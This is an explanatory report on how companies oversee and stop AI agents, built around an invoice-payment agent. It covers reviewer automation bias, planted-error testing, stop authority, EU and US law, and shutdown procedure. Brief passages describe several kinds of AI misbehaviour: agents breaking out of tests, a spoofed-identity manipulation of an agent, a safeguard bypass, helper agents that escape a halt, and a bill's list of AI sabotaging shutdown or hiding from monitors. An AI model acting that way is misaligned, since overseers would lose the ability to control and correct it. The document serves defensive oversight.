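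People who supervise agents can borrow some methods from medicine. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* suggests that clinicians form their own judgement before seeing the AI's, actively look for contradictions, and train on cases where the AI's advice is deliberately wrong. A reviewer could apply the first method by typing in the account number from the supplier's original contract before the screen shows the one the agent chose. This takes 20 seconds and makes it difficult to approve the agent's choice without thinking.

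### How much training helps

The evidence that training reduces automation bias is thin. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial in which 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six invented patients and could consult ChatGPT's suggestions. All had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate AI output critically. Half received suggestions with deliberate errors in three cases, and they scored 14 percentage points lower than the others after statistical adjustment. About 70% of participants chose to consult the suggestions, according to NEJM Clinician.

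So 20 hours of training doesn't make people immune. Since every doctor had received it, the trial can't show whether untrained doctors would have done even worse.

In *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), cadets at West Point, the US military academy, showed less automation bias than members of the public of similar age and education. The study compared 236 cadets with 702 members of the public on a target identification task, with advice from an algorithm or a human analyst. The cadets' training in military technology and responsible use of AI may be the reason, but the academy also selects its students, and they expect to use such systems in combat. Kahn and colleagues say they can't prove the training made the difference.

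Feedback on their own mistakes may help supervisors more than a course. Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants how their first three solutions had performed, and the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second, while their confidence barely changed. The study had no comparison group without feedback, so some of the gain could have come from practice.

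There is better evidence for changing what people see while they decide. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 AI-trained doctors again judged six cases, three of them with planted errors in ChatGPT's advice. Half also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings by three other AI models. This group scored 7.6 points higher than the other, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.4 to 13.9, so the true benefit could be trivial or substantial. Because the group saw both the light and the benchmark figure, their separate effects are unknown. A green light on a wrong answer might also make doctors more likely to accept it.

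None of these experiments followed people for months, so we don't know how long any benefit lasts. One result suggests that alertness fades quickly. When a silent defect came directly after a visible failure, Dissanayake and colleagues' participants fixed the defect in 12 of 24 cases. When a single correct task came in between, they fixed it in one of 11. These numbers are very small and come from different tasks.

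The company should train its reviewers, because they need to know how to match an invoice before they can review one. But it shouldn't expect an annual course to keep them sceptical during routine work months later. Shorter sessions at the screen, regular breaks, and fewer, better review requests are more likely to do that, and the company can test whether they work.

### Testing the reviewers

The override rate, the share of an agent's proposals that reviewers reject or change, is easy to collect. IMDA suggests tracking it because a low rate may mean that reviewers are rubber-stamping. It may equally mean that the agent is good, and the rate alone isn't enough to tell which.

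Planted errors can show how well reviewers catch mistakes. Suppose two reviewers check 100 payments in a day, and a risk manager has secretly planted errors in ten of them, using forged bank details, duplicate invoices and invoices for goods that never arrived. The reviewers catch six. They also reject three of the 90 payments without planted errors, and all three turn out to be wrong.

Their catch rate on planted errors is 6 ÷ 10, or 60%. If they catch genuine errors at the same rate, the three they found imply 3 ÷ 0.6 = 5 wrong payments among the 90, so two got past them. Now compare two other companies with exactly the same override rate on genuine payments, 3 in 90:

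| Situation | Wrong among 90 genuine payments | Rejected | Wrong and released | Planted errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good agent, careful reviewers | 3 | 3 | 0 | 10 of 10 |
| The invoice company | 5 | 3 | 2 | 6 of 10 |
| Bad agent, careless reviewers | 30 | 3 | 27 | 1 of 10 |

A manager who saw only the override rate would think all three were doing equally well. The invoice company must also count the errors that never reached a reviewer. If its selection rule picks out half of the wrong payments, the agent made ten errors that day, of which the reviewers stopped three and seven went out. Green would want the finance director to see a figure like this before signing anything.

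Ten planted errors make a small test. Catching six is compatible with a true catch rate anywhere from about 31% to 83%, so nobody should lose a bonus over one day's result. If the reviewers catch 60 out of 100 over ten days, the range narrows to roughly 50% to 69%. The company must also count how many correct payments they reject, since a reviewer who rejects everything would catch every planted error but also block every correct payment.

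Planted errors should do no harm if a reviewer approves them. Anthropic's experiment changed only the text of the request, so approving it ran nothing dangerous. The invoice company's payment system would have to block each planted payment after approval, and the phone number on the screen should reach a colleague who can play the supplier. The company should tell reviewers that it runs these tests, but not when.

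Reviewers will probably catch a larger share of errors in tests than in their normal work. Planting errors makes mistakes more common than usual, and research by Lyell and Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people tend to be most complacent about systems that are nearly always right. This is also a reason to keep planting errors, because the tests may keep reviewers alert. The planted errors should be copied from past incidents, not invented, so that they are about as hard to spot as real ones.

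Response time is a useful second measure. In the coding experiment, participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching for review times that fall while approvals stay constant, or that fail to rise when cases get harder. They would also track whether reviewers still ask for more information when the stakes are higher. For payments, an organisation could count phone calls to suppliers. IMDA also suggests looking for reviewers whose decisions differ sharply from their colleagues', though these reviewers may just be handling all the difficult suppliers.

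It may be worth asking reviewers whether they were less thorough than usual, though asking how confident they are is close to useless. Sixteen participants in the coding experiment fixed one silent defect and missed the other. On average, they rated their thoroughness almost one point higher on a five-point scale for the defect they fixed. A supervisor could ask at the end of the day which cases felt rushed and look at those again.

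Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that these tests are also surveillance, so the results, like the log entries, should stay out of performance reviews. Mitchell and colleagues propose responding to missed errors with a break, a change of task or more training. If the whole team catches a smaller share of errors at month end, the remedy is to give each person fewer cases.

### Keeping the skill

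Reviewers can also lose the knowledge they were hired for. Mitchell and colleagues trace this worry to the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who in 1983 described an irony of automation: the more a machine does, the less practice its operators get and the less ready they are when it fails.

The best-known recent evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for growths that could become cancer. *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk After Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations done without AI before and after four centres in Poland introduced an AI tool to highlight suspicious growths. Experienced doctors working without the tool found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients in the three months before its introduction and 22.4% in the three months after.

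A fall of six percentage points in so short a time is alarming if the tool caused it. The study could not establish that, because it didn't assign patients at random and other things may have changed at the centres, such as the workload or the kind of patient examined without AI. It also didn't test whether the skill came back with practice. Still, these doctors had done thousands of examinations, whereas a new accounts clerk would have much less skill to lose and might never develop more.

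IMDA is also concerned that agents tend to take over the entry-level tasks from which new staff used to learn the job. A company may then have nobody who can run a critical process when the agent is unavailable. IMDA advises organisations to identify the core capabilities of each job and give people enough training and real work to maintain those capabilities.

Some skills can be lost without harm, such as an accountant's ability to do long division quickly. But a payments reviewer needs the same skill to spot a bad match as to make a good one, so the company can't treat that skill as obsolete while it relies on human review.

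One way to preserve the skill without taking much time is for each reviewer to spend a morning every fortnight processing invoices with the agent's answers hidden. At two minutes each, a reviewer can process 90 invoices in three hours. Comparing the results with the agent's would also reveal errors by both the reviewer and the agent. New staff should do this work for several weeks before they approve anything the agent proposes. The company will be tempted to cancel these mornings whenever it is busy, which is when reviewers are most likely to approve the agent's work without checking it.

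### What EU law requires in December 2026

Article 4 of the EU AI Act concerns AI literacy, the skills and knowledge people need to use AI in an informed way and understand its risks and benefits. It applies to providers and deployers of AI systems, including those that are not high-risk, so it applies to the invoice company. It covers the company's employees and others who operate AI on its behalf, such as an outside bookkeeping firm.

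The AI Act's duty on AI literacy became weaker on 27 July 2026. Organisations previously had to take measures to ensure, to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy. They must now take measures to support the development of AI literacy, and the new text adds that this "does not require providers or deployers to guarantee any specific level" of literacy in any individual. Measures must still take account of people's knowledge and experience, the context in which they use the system, and the people affected by it. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows the old and new versions side by side.

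A company that does nothing is still in breach of the law, but the minimum it must do is less clear. Before the amendment, the European Commission said in guidance that merely asking staff to read a system's instructions might be ineffective and insufficient. That remains good advice, though a company could now argue that the law requires less. The Commission must publish practical examples of compliance, and the European AI Board, which brings together the member states, must adopt recommendations with common objectives.

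The stricter duty in Article 26, to appoint competent and trained overseers, will apply from December 2027 at the earliest. It will cover only high-risk systems, which probably don't include the invoice agent. Under the Act, these overseers should also be able to notice anomalies, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the system's output and override it. As Mitchell and colleagues point out, such rules describe what overseers must be able to do but barely address whether anyone realistically can.

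Article 4 of the EU AI Act requires the invoice company to support its reviewers' AI literacy, but not to check whether they catch forged letters. A certificate of attendance may be enough to comply. The company should also record the errors it planted to test reviewers, the share they caught and what it changed when that share fell.

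## Who may stop an agent, and on what evidence

A reviewer who spots a forged invoice can reject that payment, but the agent will make another about 14 seconds later, possibly to the same forger. Someone needs the power to halt more than one payment. A pause halts the agent temporarily and keeps its state, so that people can examine its work and let it resume. A stop ends the agent's activity and withdraws the access it needs to continue. Either one delays payments to honest suppliers, so the company should decide in advance who may order one and how sure they have to be.

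### Four questions about a stop

Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, argues that the phrase "kill switch" makes stopping AI sound like an engineering problem, when much of the difficulty is legal and institutional. Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University in Israel, asks the same four questions about escalators, chemical plants, railways and AI agents. Applied to the invoice agent, they look like this:

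| Question | Escalator | Chemical plant | Invoice agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| What can people interrupt? (technical affordances) | The whole machine, at once and usually safely | The process, in a fixed order, because an abrupt halt can cause an explosion | One payment, one supplier's payments or the whole agent |
| Who may do it? (interruption authority) | Anyone present | Trained operators, regulators and courts | Whoever the company names |
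| What evidence is enough? (epistemic triggers) | A danger people can see | A reading beyond a limit set in advance | Often nobody has decided |
| Whose knowledge counts? (epistemic standing) | Any bystander's | Certified experts' and officials' | Reviewers, suppliers and the vendor each know a part |

The fourth question is easy to overlook. A supplier who calls to say that its payment never arrived has strong evidence of a fault, but the call has no effect if the company acts only on alerts from its own software.

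Perez thinks that, with agents, the ability to stop a system, the knowledge of danger and the incentive to act are split among different parties. The party with legal authority to stop the system may lack the technical means, whoever sees the danger may have neither, and the party that profits from the system has little reason to interrupt it. In the forged-letter fraud, the supplier would notice the missing money first but have no control over the agent. The vendor could disable its product but wouldn't see the fraud. The company could cut off the agent's access to the bank, but only if someone there believed the supplier.

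### How often anyone stops harmful AI

To see what happens in practice, Perez used the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near harms. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently coded 1,400 incidents under fixed instructions. Perez settled their disagreements by rules chosen in advance and by personally reviewing the harder cases. Perez excluded 187 incidents in which AI was incidental to the harm, leaving 1,213.

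Nothing stopped the system in 972 of the incidents, or about 80%. An apology, a later software fix or a withdrawal after the harm was complete did not count as a stop. Among the 241 incidents with a stop, a company withdrew its own system in 76, a government agency intervened in 58, a court in 41, and a platform or cloud provider in 34. A technical cutoff inside the system worked in the remaining 32.

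In 340 of the 972 incidents without a stop, someone had the means to stop the system and did not use it. In the other 632, a stop was possible in principle but something was missing. Perez classed the missing element as either legal authority or technology:

| Type of harm | Authority missing | Technology missing | Share missing authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic | 128 | 11 | 92% |
| Societal | 129 | 14 | 90% |
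| Informational | 236 | 50 | 83% |
| Physical | 13 | 51 | 20% |

In one case of missing authority, American courts used COMPAS, software that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. The software's inaccuracy and racial bias were well documented, but no institution was responsible for suspending it. In one of the technical cases, a shopping-centre security robot ran into a small child because nobody had yet built sensors good enough to stop it in time.

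The 80% comes from a catalogue of things that went wrong, and a company that stops an agent in time often has no harm to report. The true share of dangerous episodes that someone interrupts is therefore probably higher, though nobody knows by how much. The two models agreed on what had stopped the system in 80% of the retained incidents, but they agreed on whether a stop was feasible in only 60%. Perez also rechecked 24 cases on which the models had agreed, chosen because they were difficult or serious, and changed the coding in five.

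The division between legal and technical gaps is weaker still. Perez instructed the models to class deepfakes and similar content spread through platforms as legal gaps, because the main thing missing was a duty to take them down. Both models cited this rule in 249 of the 506 cases of missing authority. If all 249 counted as technical gaps instead, the share missing authority would fall from 80% to about 41%. Perez acknowledges that the finding depends heavily on this choice.

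The figures for agents are suggestive at best. Someone stopped the system in 32% of the 120 incidents involving agents, compared with 18% for systems with no autonomy, but the models were least reliable at judging autonomy. Technology was missing in 30 of the 35 agent cases where a stop was possible but absent. Most of those 30 involved vehicles and robots, and only six involved software agents. A company can usually cut a payment agent's access to the bank, which is easier than making a car detect a lorry. The 340 incidents in which someone could have acted and didn't are therefore probably more relevant to such an agent.

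### Why people leave the button alone

Shortly before five in the morning on 27 February 2026, Steven McCluskey fell at the bottom of an escalator at Davis station, near Boston. His shirt caught in the steps and tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes. Two pulled at him briefly, but nobody pressed the marked stop button beside them, which anyone was allowed to use. A transit employee stopped the escalator at 5.21, and McCluskey died ten days later.

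Indifference may explain some of this, but Perez cites research on security footage in which at least one bystander intervened in nine out of ten public conflicts. The riders who pulled at McCluskey wanted to help and apparently didn't think of the button. Afterwards the transit authority ran a campaign reminding people to use it. When the same escalator trapped another rider in July, someone stopped it within about two minutes. This is only one comparison, and the second rescuers may have remembered the death more than the campaign. Still, reminders take little enough effort that this evidence is sufficient reason to try them.

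Professionals hesitate too. Pilots are supposed to abandon a landing if the approach is unstable, for instance because the aircraft is too fast. According to a Flight Safety Foundation study that Perez cites, they do so in only about 3% of such approaches. Most unstable approaches presumably end in a normal landing, so pilots learn that continuing is fine. A payments supervisor who has seen ten strange totals turn out to be month-end bonuses will learn the same lesson.

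People can also miss a new danger when they mistake it for a familiar problem. At a DuPont chemical plant in Texas in 2014, alarms showed high pressure in the equipment. The operators blamed a common, long-standing problem with condensate, but the cause was a toxic chemical, whose release killed four workers.

Fear of reprisal may also keep people from acting, presumably more so at work than on an escalator. The Supreme Court recognised in 1980 that American workers may refuse a task they reasonably believe would cause death or serious injury. California and Connecticut also forbid developers of the most advanced AI from retaliating against safety staff who report a catastrophic risk. Neither protection would help an accounts clerk who delays $2 million of payments because of a suspicion.

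It is unclear how much people's behaviour changes when they are protected from reprisal. The escalator riders had no employer to fear, and the pilots had a rule on their side, so protection alone is probably not enough. But it is easy to provide, and without it a clerk has an obvious reason to wait for someone else to act. The company could promise in writing not to discipline anyone for a pause made in good faith, even if it proves unnecessary. It should also charge the cost of pauses to a central budget. Otherwise the head of accounts payable pays for every false alarm, and the head's displeasure could discourage staff from pausing the agent.

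### When a pause is worth its cost

The company should pause the agent when the expected loss avoided is greater than the cost of pausing. If *p* is the probability that something is wrong, *L* the loss that a pause would then avoid, and *C* the cost of pausing, this means pausing when *p* × *L* > *C*, or equivalently when *p* > *C* / *L*.

Suppose a half-day pause costs $6,000 in overtime and late-payment charges, and a fraud in progress would cost another $400,000. Pausing is worthwhile if the chance of fraud is above 6,000 / 400,000, or 1.5%. A pause saves $4,000 on average at a 1% chance of fraud, which is less than it costs, and $20,000 at a 5% chance, which is much more.

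Most people would find a threshold of 1.5% surprisingly low. If staff paused the agent every time the probability was exactly 1.5%, about 66 of every 67 pauses would be false alarms. The 67 pauses would cost $402,000 and avoid one loss of $400,000, so the company would roughly break even. A manager who demands an explanation after each false alarm will teach people to wait until they are fairly sure, which could mean a probability of 50%, more than 30 times the threshold.

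The threshold depends on what someone proposes to halt, and when:

| Action | Cost | Loss avoided | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold one payment while a reviewer rings the supplier | $15 | $7,500 | 0.2% |
| Hold all payments to recently changed accounts for a day | $600 | $400,000 | 0.15% |
| Pause the whole agent for half a day | $6,000 | $400,000 | 1.5% |
| Pause the whole agent after half the money has gone | $6,000 | $200,000 | 3% |
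| Pause the whole agent on the last day of the month | $20,000 | $400,000 | 5% |

If the suspicion concerns changed bank details, holding only the payments affected by the change avoids the same loss at a tenth of the cost of pausing the whole agent. A full pause makes sense when nobody knows where the fault is. Waiting until the afternoon for better evidence may make the supervisor more certain, but it will leave less money to save, as the fourth row shows.

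Staff at a payments desk cannot tell a 1% chance from a 2% chance, so the company has to turn the rule into signs they can recognise, which it can do by looking at old alerts. If two suppliers reported missing money on the same day on 40 past occasions, and two of those occasions turned out to be fraud, the probability of fraud is about 5% and staff should pause the agent whenever this happens. The estimate is rough because it rests on only two frauds, but even half that rate would justify a pause on an ordinary day.

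There are two reasons to pause an agent earlier than this calculation would justify. It counts only the company's money unless someone adds the harm to others, such as a small supplier that can't pay its staff. It also treats a 1% chance of losing $400,000 as equivalent to a certain loss of $4,000, which is reasonable for a large company but not for one that the larger loss would bankrupt.

### Wide authority and false alarms

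Letting more people pause the agent will produce more false alarms. Suppose extending the power from three people to 20 adds five unnecessary pauses a year, at a total cost of $30,000. This pays for itself if it raises the yearly chance of preventing a $400,000 loss by more than 7.5 percentage points. That seems plausible if the 17 extra people include those who talk to suppliers, but doubtful if they work in marketing.

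Some false alarms are malicious. The British train operator Greater Anglia recorded 219 deliberate misuses of its passenger alarms in 2018, which caused more than 4,100 minutes of delay, or about 19 minutes each. Washington's transit authority once avoided publicising the stop buttons on its escalators because it feared pranksters. It put up prominent signs only after a rider's clothing caught in an escalator and strangled them.

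Railways let any passenger raise the alarm but limit what it does, which works better than hiding it. On current trains, an alarm at a platform applies the brakes. Between stations, it alerts the driver, who decides whether to stop there or continue to the next platform, where people can get out safely. Britain fines anyone who uses the alarm without reasonable cause. A company can likewise discipline people who pause an agent as a prank, while protecting those who make an honest mistake.

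Toyota divides the power to stop its production line in a similar way. Any worker who notices a defect can pull a cord to call a team leader, and the line stops only if they can't solve the problem before the car reaches the end of that work station. After a 2012 fire at Chevron's Richmond refinery, California adopted a comparable rule for oil refineries. Any employee may recommend a shutdown because of a safety hazard, and the qualified operator in charge of the unit may order one. In both cases, the person who sees the problem can start the process without judging whether the whole plant should stop.

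### Levels of authority for the invoice agent

The invoice company could divide the power like this:

| Action | Who may take it | Evidence needed | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold one payment, or all payments to one supplier | Any employee | An honest doubt, or a call from the supplier | Until a reviewer has checked |
| Pause the whole agent | The accounts clerk, the reviewers or the duty officer | A sign on the written list, or a fault nobody can locate | Until the duty officer decides, normally within 30 minutes |
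| Stop the agent | The duty officer, the agent owner or IT security | A confirmed fault, or a pause that has not revealed the cause | Until someone approves a restart |
| Restart after a stop | The risk manager | A known cause, a tested repair and a check of the affected payments | Until the next stop |

The duty officer is the payments supervisor on shift. If the duty officer doesn't answer, the agent should stay paused. Victorian railways had a similar rule for the small explosive charges that crews laid on the track to warn the next train. Under the Metropolitan Railway's rule book of 1898, a driver who heard the explosion and then saw no signal had to treat the missing signal as a danger signal.

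The person who pauses the agent also needs a prompt reply. At Holland Park station in London in 2013, smoke filled a carriage and passengers pulled the alarm. The alarm worked, but nobody told the passengers that it had, the doors stayed shut, and about thirteen people climbed out onto the track. An accounts clerk who pauses an agent and hears nothing for an hour may not bother to pause it next time.

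Someone other than the agent owner should approve a restart, because the owner is under pressure to clear the backlog. The person who ordered the stop may also be too eager to prove that it was necessary, or too embarrassed to keep it in force. Aviation is stricter about restarts. In March 2019 the US Federal Aviation Administration grounded the Boeing 737 MAX within days of its second fatal crash, before anyone had established the cause. It let the aircraft fly again only 20 months later, after specifying the corrections that each one needed. The invoice company doesn't need that long. After a false alarm, the duty officer should be able to end the pause in minutes. A slow restart makes pausing more disruptive, so people will want stronger evidence before they do it again.

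The company must also check who gave a stop order. Perez describes an agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges because a stranger had changed their display name to match the owner's. Stop orders should go through a separate control that checks the sender's identity, and the agent should not decide whether to obey.

The vendor may also be able to stop an agent. IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* asks whether the vendor or the customer's chief information officer should be the one to stop AI that is built into business software. Both have a good claim, because the vendor may be the first to learn of a fault that affects all 50 of its customers, while the customer knows which of its suppliers can't wait to be paid. The contract could let the vendor pause the agent for a shared fault if it tells customers immediately, but leave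 each customer to decide when its own agent restarts.

### What the law requires

Perez surveyed forty instruments for governing AI, including laws, technical standards and companies' own safety policies. Seven contain binding requirements about stopping: the EU's AI Act, two Chinese measures, two Korean laws, Vietnam's AI law and California's AI Transparency Act. Only three provide for halting a system in operation, while the others mostly provide for suspending a service or someone's right to use it. None fully specifies how several parties should coordinate a stop, what they must preserve, or when the system may resume.

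The count of seven out of forty slightly understates what the law provides. The forty include thirteen similar American state laws on companion chatbots, and counting those as one would make it seven out of 28. Perez also left out laws on older activities that now use AI, such as driving laws, which a regulator can use to take driverless cars off the road. Still, the seven laws have gaps. Korea, for example, lets the head of any central government agency demand an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to life or body, but no particular agency is responsible for acting, so each might wait for another.

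Two articles of the EU's AI Act cover stopping a high-risk system. Article 14(4)(e) requires providers to design the system so that the people overseeing it can interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt "in a safe state", a term the Act doesn't define. Article 26(5) requires deployers to suspend use when they have "reason to consider" that even correct use may be risky.

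The law requires a stop button and sometimes requires the deployer to stop the system, but the deployer largely decides for itself when to do so. Perez points out that the deployer monitors the system against instructions the provider wrote, and has no independent way to discover what they omit. Perez would also have deployers report serious incidents to the provider and the authorities at the same time, instead of to the provider first. That seems right, since the provider has an interest in how the incident is first presented.

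Article 14 does not give any public authority the power to press the stop button. National authorities can order a provider to correct, withdraw or recall a risky system, and may give it up to 15 working days to comply. An agent making 2,000 decisions a day would make 30,000 in that time. The Commission can separately require developers of general-purpose models to restrict, withdraw or recall them, and can fine developers that do not comply.

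Articles 14 and 26 do not apply yet and probably won't cover the invoice agent. The company can still divide responsibility as they do, by requiring the vendor to provide a working stop control and writing its own rule for when staff must use it. That rule should be more specific than Article 26's "reason to consider".

### The order to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most capable models, and the two sides disagreed about almost everything in Perez's four questions. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. It gave Claude Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, only to selected organisations that defend computer networks or run infrastructure. On the evening of 12 June the company received a letter ordering it to suspend all foreign nationals' access to both models, including that of its own foreign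 employees. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could cut off all its users but had no reliable way to check their nationality in real time. As a result, an order aimed at foreigners also cut off Americans.

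The government's authority was also uncertain. Earlier that month, an executive order had set up a voluntary framework for reviewing advanced models but had not authorised mandatory licensing. The Commerce Department relied on export controls instead. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, found the legal authority plausible but the facts unclear. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog expressed more doubt that export rules could apply to the models themselves, rather than to particular outputs released to users.

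The main dispute was over the evidence. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood the concern to be a way round Fable's safeguards, which essentially meant asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. It said that the demonstration it reviewed had found only a few minor vulnerabilities, all previously known, and that other public models could find them too. It argued that if such evidence were generally enough to withdraw a model used by hundreds of millions of people, new releases would halt across the industry.

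Under the pause rule, Anthropic's best argument concerns *L*, the loss avoided. If attackers could get the same help from another model, withdrawing Fable would avoid very little harm even if the bypass worked every time. The cost of withdrawing it was plainly large. But this account comes from the company that had to stop, and the government may have known something it couldn't disclose. The government did not announce the order, its reasons or its legal basis at the time, as Just Security noted, so outsiders could not estimate either side of the calculation.

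The government's review of Fable before its release does not settle the matter either, although CEPA, a Washington policy institute, emphasised it. New evidence can appear three days after a launch, and a regulator that waits for proof may act too late. The 737 MAX order also rested on preliminary evidence, but it followed two crashes, and the aviation regulator published the order and later the required repairs.

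The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic had trained a classifier, a program that screens requests, to block the bypass. The concern was therefore specific enough to fix, though that doesn't show how serious it was. An emergency order with secret reasons may be defensible for a few days if an independent body can examine those reasons, but this one lasted 18 days. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a transparent process set out in statute. A proposal published in War on the Rocks calls for a review agency with emergency powers, which would at least establish beforehand who decides.

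### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (US House of Representatives, 2026), a bill introduced in Congress on 23 July, would give that decision to the Secretary of Homeland Security. It would require companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue from the most expensive AI systems to be able to stop a model from producing output, cut off users, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down. The bill, which Congress has not passed, would not apply to the invoice company, but it could apply to the developer of the model its agent runs on.

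The Secretary could act after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. The bill lists four kinds:

- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down
- unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage
- concealment by the system of its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
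- a loss of control, in which the system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend

The response would have to be proportionate, so the Secretary could suspend one pattern of use and leave everyone else's access alone. The company would have to preserve the model and its operating records, notify users where practicable and confirm that it had complied, which officials would verify. Disobeying an order could cost up to $20 million a day. The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. If the Secretary didn't reply within five days, the request would fail. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days of the order.

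The bill improves considerably on an unpublished letter because it names the official, lists the grounds and allows a court to review the decision. It probably wouldn't have authorised the June order, since a way round a model's safeguards is not in itself a covered incident. Whether that is a strength depends on how dangerous one thinks the bypass was. Perez objects that the bill responds to completed incidents and not to imminent harm. This is fair for the death and damage thresholds, but less so for concealment or interference with a shutdown, which can occur before anyone gets hurt.

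The bill's exception for testing may be a bigger problem. It excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing", although OpenAI had disclosed two days before the bill was introduced that its test agents had broken into Hugging Face. OpenAI could argue that the break-in was part of a structured test, and the government could reply that the test legally ended when the agents reached the open internet. Congress could resolve this by limiting the exception to effects that stay inside the test environment.

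The bill also sets no expiry date for a stop order and no conditions for lifting it. Perez proposes that emergency orders state their reasons, lapse after a short period unless the government shows again that they are necessary, and specify what must happen before the system can resume. The last requirement would matter most to a company in Anthropic's position, which otherwise has to guess what to fix.

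## What has to happen when an agent is stopped

When the duty officer orders the invoice agent to stop, some of its payments are still queued in the accounting system, some are passing through the bank, and others have already reached a supplier or a fraudster. Switching off the agent prevents new payments but may do nothing about these. A full stop takes several steps, and the company controls only some of them:

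| Step | Who controls it | What may carry on |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Halt new actions | The company, or the vendor if it hosts the agent | Payments already in the queue |
| 2. Withdraw credentials and network access | The company, the bank and the vendor, each for its own systems | Open sessions, and copies of keys stored elsewhere |
| 3. Halt any agents it started | Usually the vendor | Helper agents with their own credentials, and scheduled jobs |
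| 4. Cancel or recall payments | The bank | Transfers that have reached another bank |
| 5. Put connected systems in a safe state | The company's finance and IT staff | Other software that uses records the agent changed |
| 6. Preserve the evidence | The company, the vendor and the bank | Automatic deletion of old logs |
| 7. Tell those affected | The company, and the vendor for its other customers | The same fault at a customer nobody has told |
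| 8. Repair the damage | The company, with help from the bank and the vendor | Losses that nobody has found |

The sixth step has to begin alongside the first, because cleaning up can destroy evidence. IT staff should copy the agent's memory, its queue and the affected records before they delete or rebuild anything, but copying must not delay the halt. They should also ask the vendor and the bank to suspend their deletion schedules.

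### Cutting the agent off

The NCSC's interim advice of August 2026 is mainly for organisations that build environments for highly autonomous agents. Turner reports in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* that the advice calls for these organisations to be able to "pull the plug" immediately whenever anyone detects or reports an incident. A supplier's phone call would count as a report.

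The NCSC warns that stopping the agent's process may not be enough. It wants controls that can quickly restrict the agent's network access and cut its connection to the infrastructure that runs the model. Different companies hold these controls for the invoice agent. If the agent runs on the vendor's servers and connects directly to the bank, blocking it from the company's own network will not stop it from paying invoices. The company therefore needs a way to have the bank suspend the agent's access without locking out the staff who must take over.

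Credentials need the same attention. The NCSC counts every key, access grant and logged-in session available to an agent as part of its "blast radius", the area it could damage, and recommends giving credentials the shortest workable lifetime. If the invoice agent's permission to pay expires every 15 minutes, the company can limit it to about 63 more payments by refusing to renew that permission, even if every other control fails. The NCSC also suggests a proxy, an intermediate program that adds the credentials to each request. The agent never holds a key it could copy, and the company can cut the agent off by disabling the proxy.

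Agents can also start other agents. The Australian Signals Directorate's joint guidance, issued by six agencies, warns that operators may not always see these sub-agents or the chains of delegation leading to them. If the invoice agent starts a helper for each of 20 large suppliers and every helper has its own credentials, halting the parent may leave the helpers paying invoices. The simplest safeguard is to make each helper's permission depend on the parent's, so that withdrawing the parent's permission also withdraws the helpers'.

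### Payments already on their way

Gulf News points out that stopping an agent may not cancel a payment instruction it has already sent. Staff have to find out whether each payment is pending, complete or still possible to stop. They should work from the bank's list, because the agent's dashboard can show no activity while the bank is still processing earlier instructions.

A sudden halt can also leave work half finished. If the agent pays a supplier €3,000 but loses access before marking the invoice as paid, the ledger still shows it as unpaid, and a clerk or the restarted agent may pay it again. Before anyone makes another payment, finance staff should compare the ledger with the bank's list of payments and lock every invoice whose status is unclear.

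Supplier records need checking too. If the agent accepted a fraudster's bank details, they stay in the file after the agent stops, and an ordinary monthly payment run that uses no AI could send the fraudster more money. The company should block payments to every account the agent changed since the fault began. Restoring the whole file from last week's backup would remove the fraudster's details, but it would also erase genuine changes. Reversing the agent's changes individually is safer, but this is possible only if the log contains the old values.

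### How many payments leave before the halt

The number of payments that leave between the start of a fault and the halt is the agent's rate multiplied by the total delay:

payments = rate × (detection time + decision time + execution time)

Detection time runs from the start of the fault until somebody notices. Decision time runs from then until someone orders the halt, and execution time is how long the halt takes to work. The invoice agent makes 250 payments an hour. If staff notice a fault after 30 minutes, take 45 minutes to find someone willing to decide, and need five minutes to cut the agent off, about 333 payments leave. The table shows how this changes with shorter delays:

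| Change | Detection | Decision | Execution | Payments before the halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 min | 45 min | 5 min | 333 |
| Instant cutoff | 30 min | 45 min | 0 min | 313 |
| Duty officer decides in 2 minutes | 30 min | 2 min | 5 min | 154 |
| The same, and staff notice after 10 minutes | 10 min | 2 min | 5 min | 71 |

Each minute of delay, at any stage, lets about four more payments through, so the company should start with the delays that are cheapest to shorten. A faster switch would prevent at most 21 payments, whereas a duty officer who answers the phone and has a written rule to follow would prevent 179. Letting the clerk pause the agent before calling the duty officer would work at least as well.
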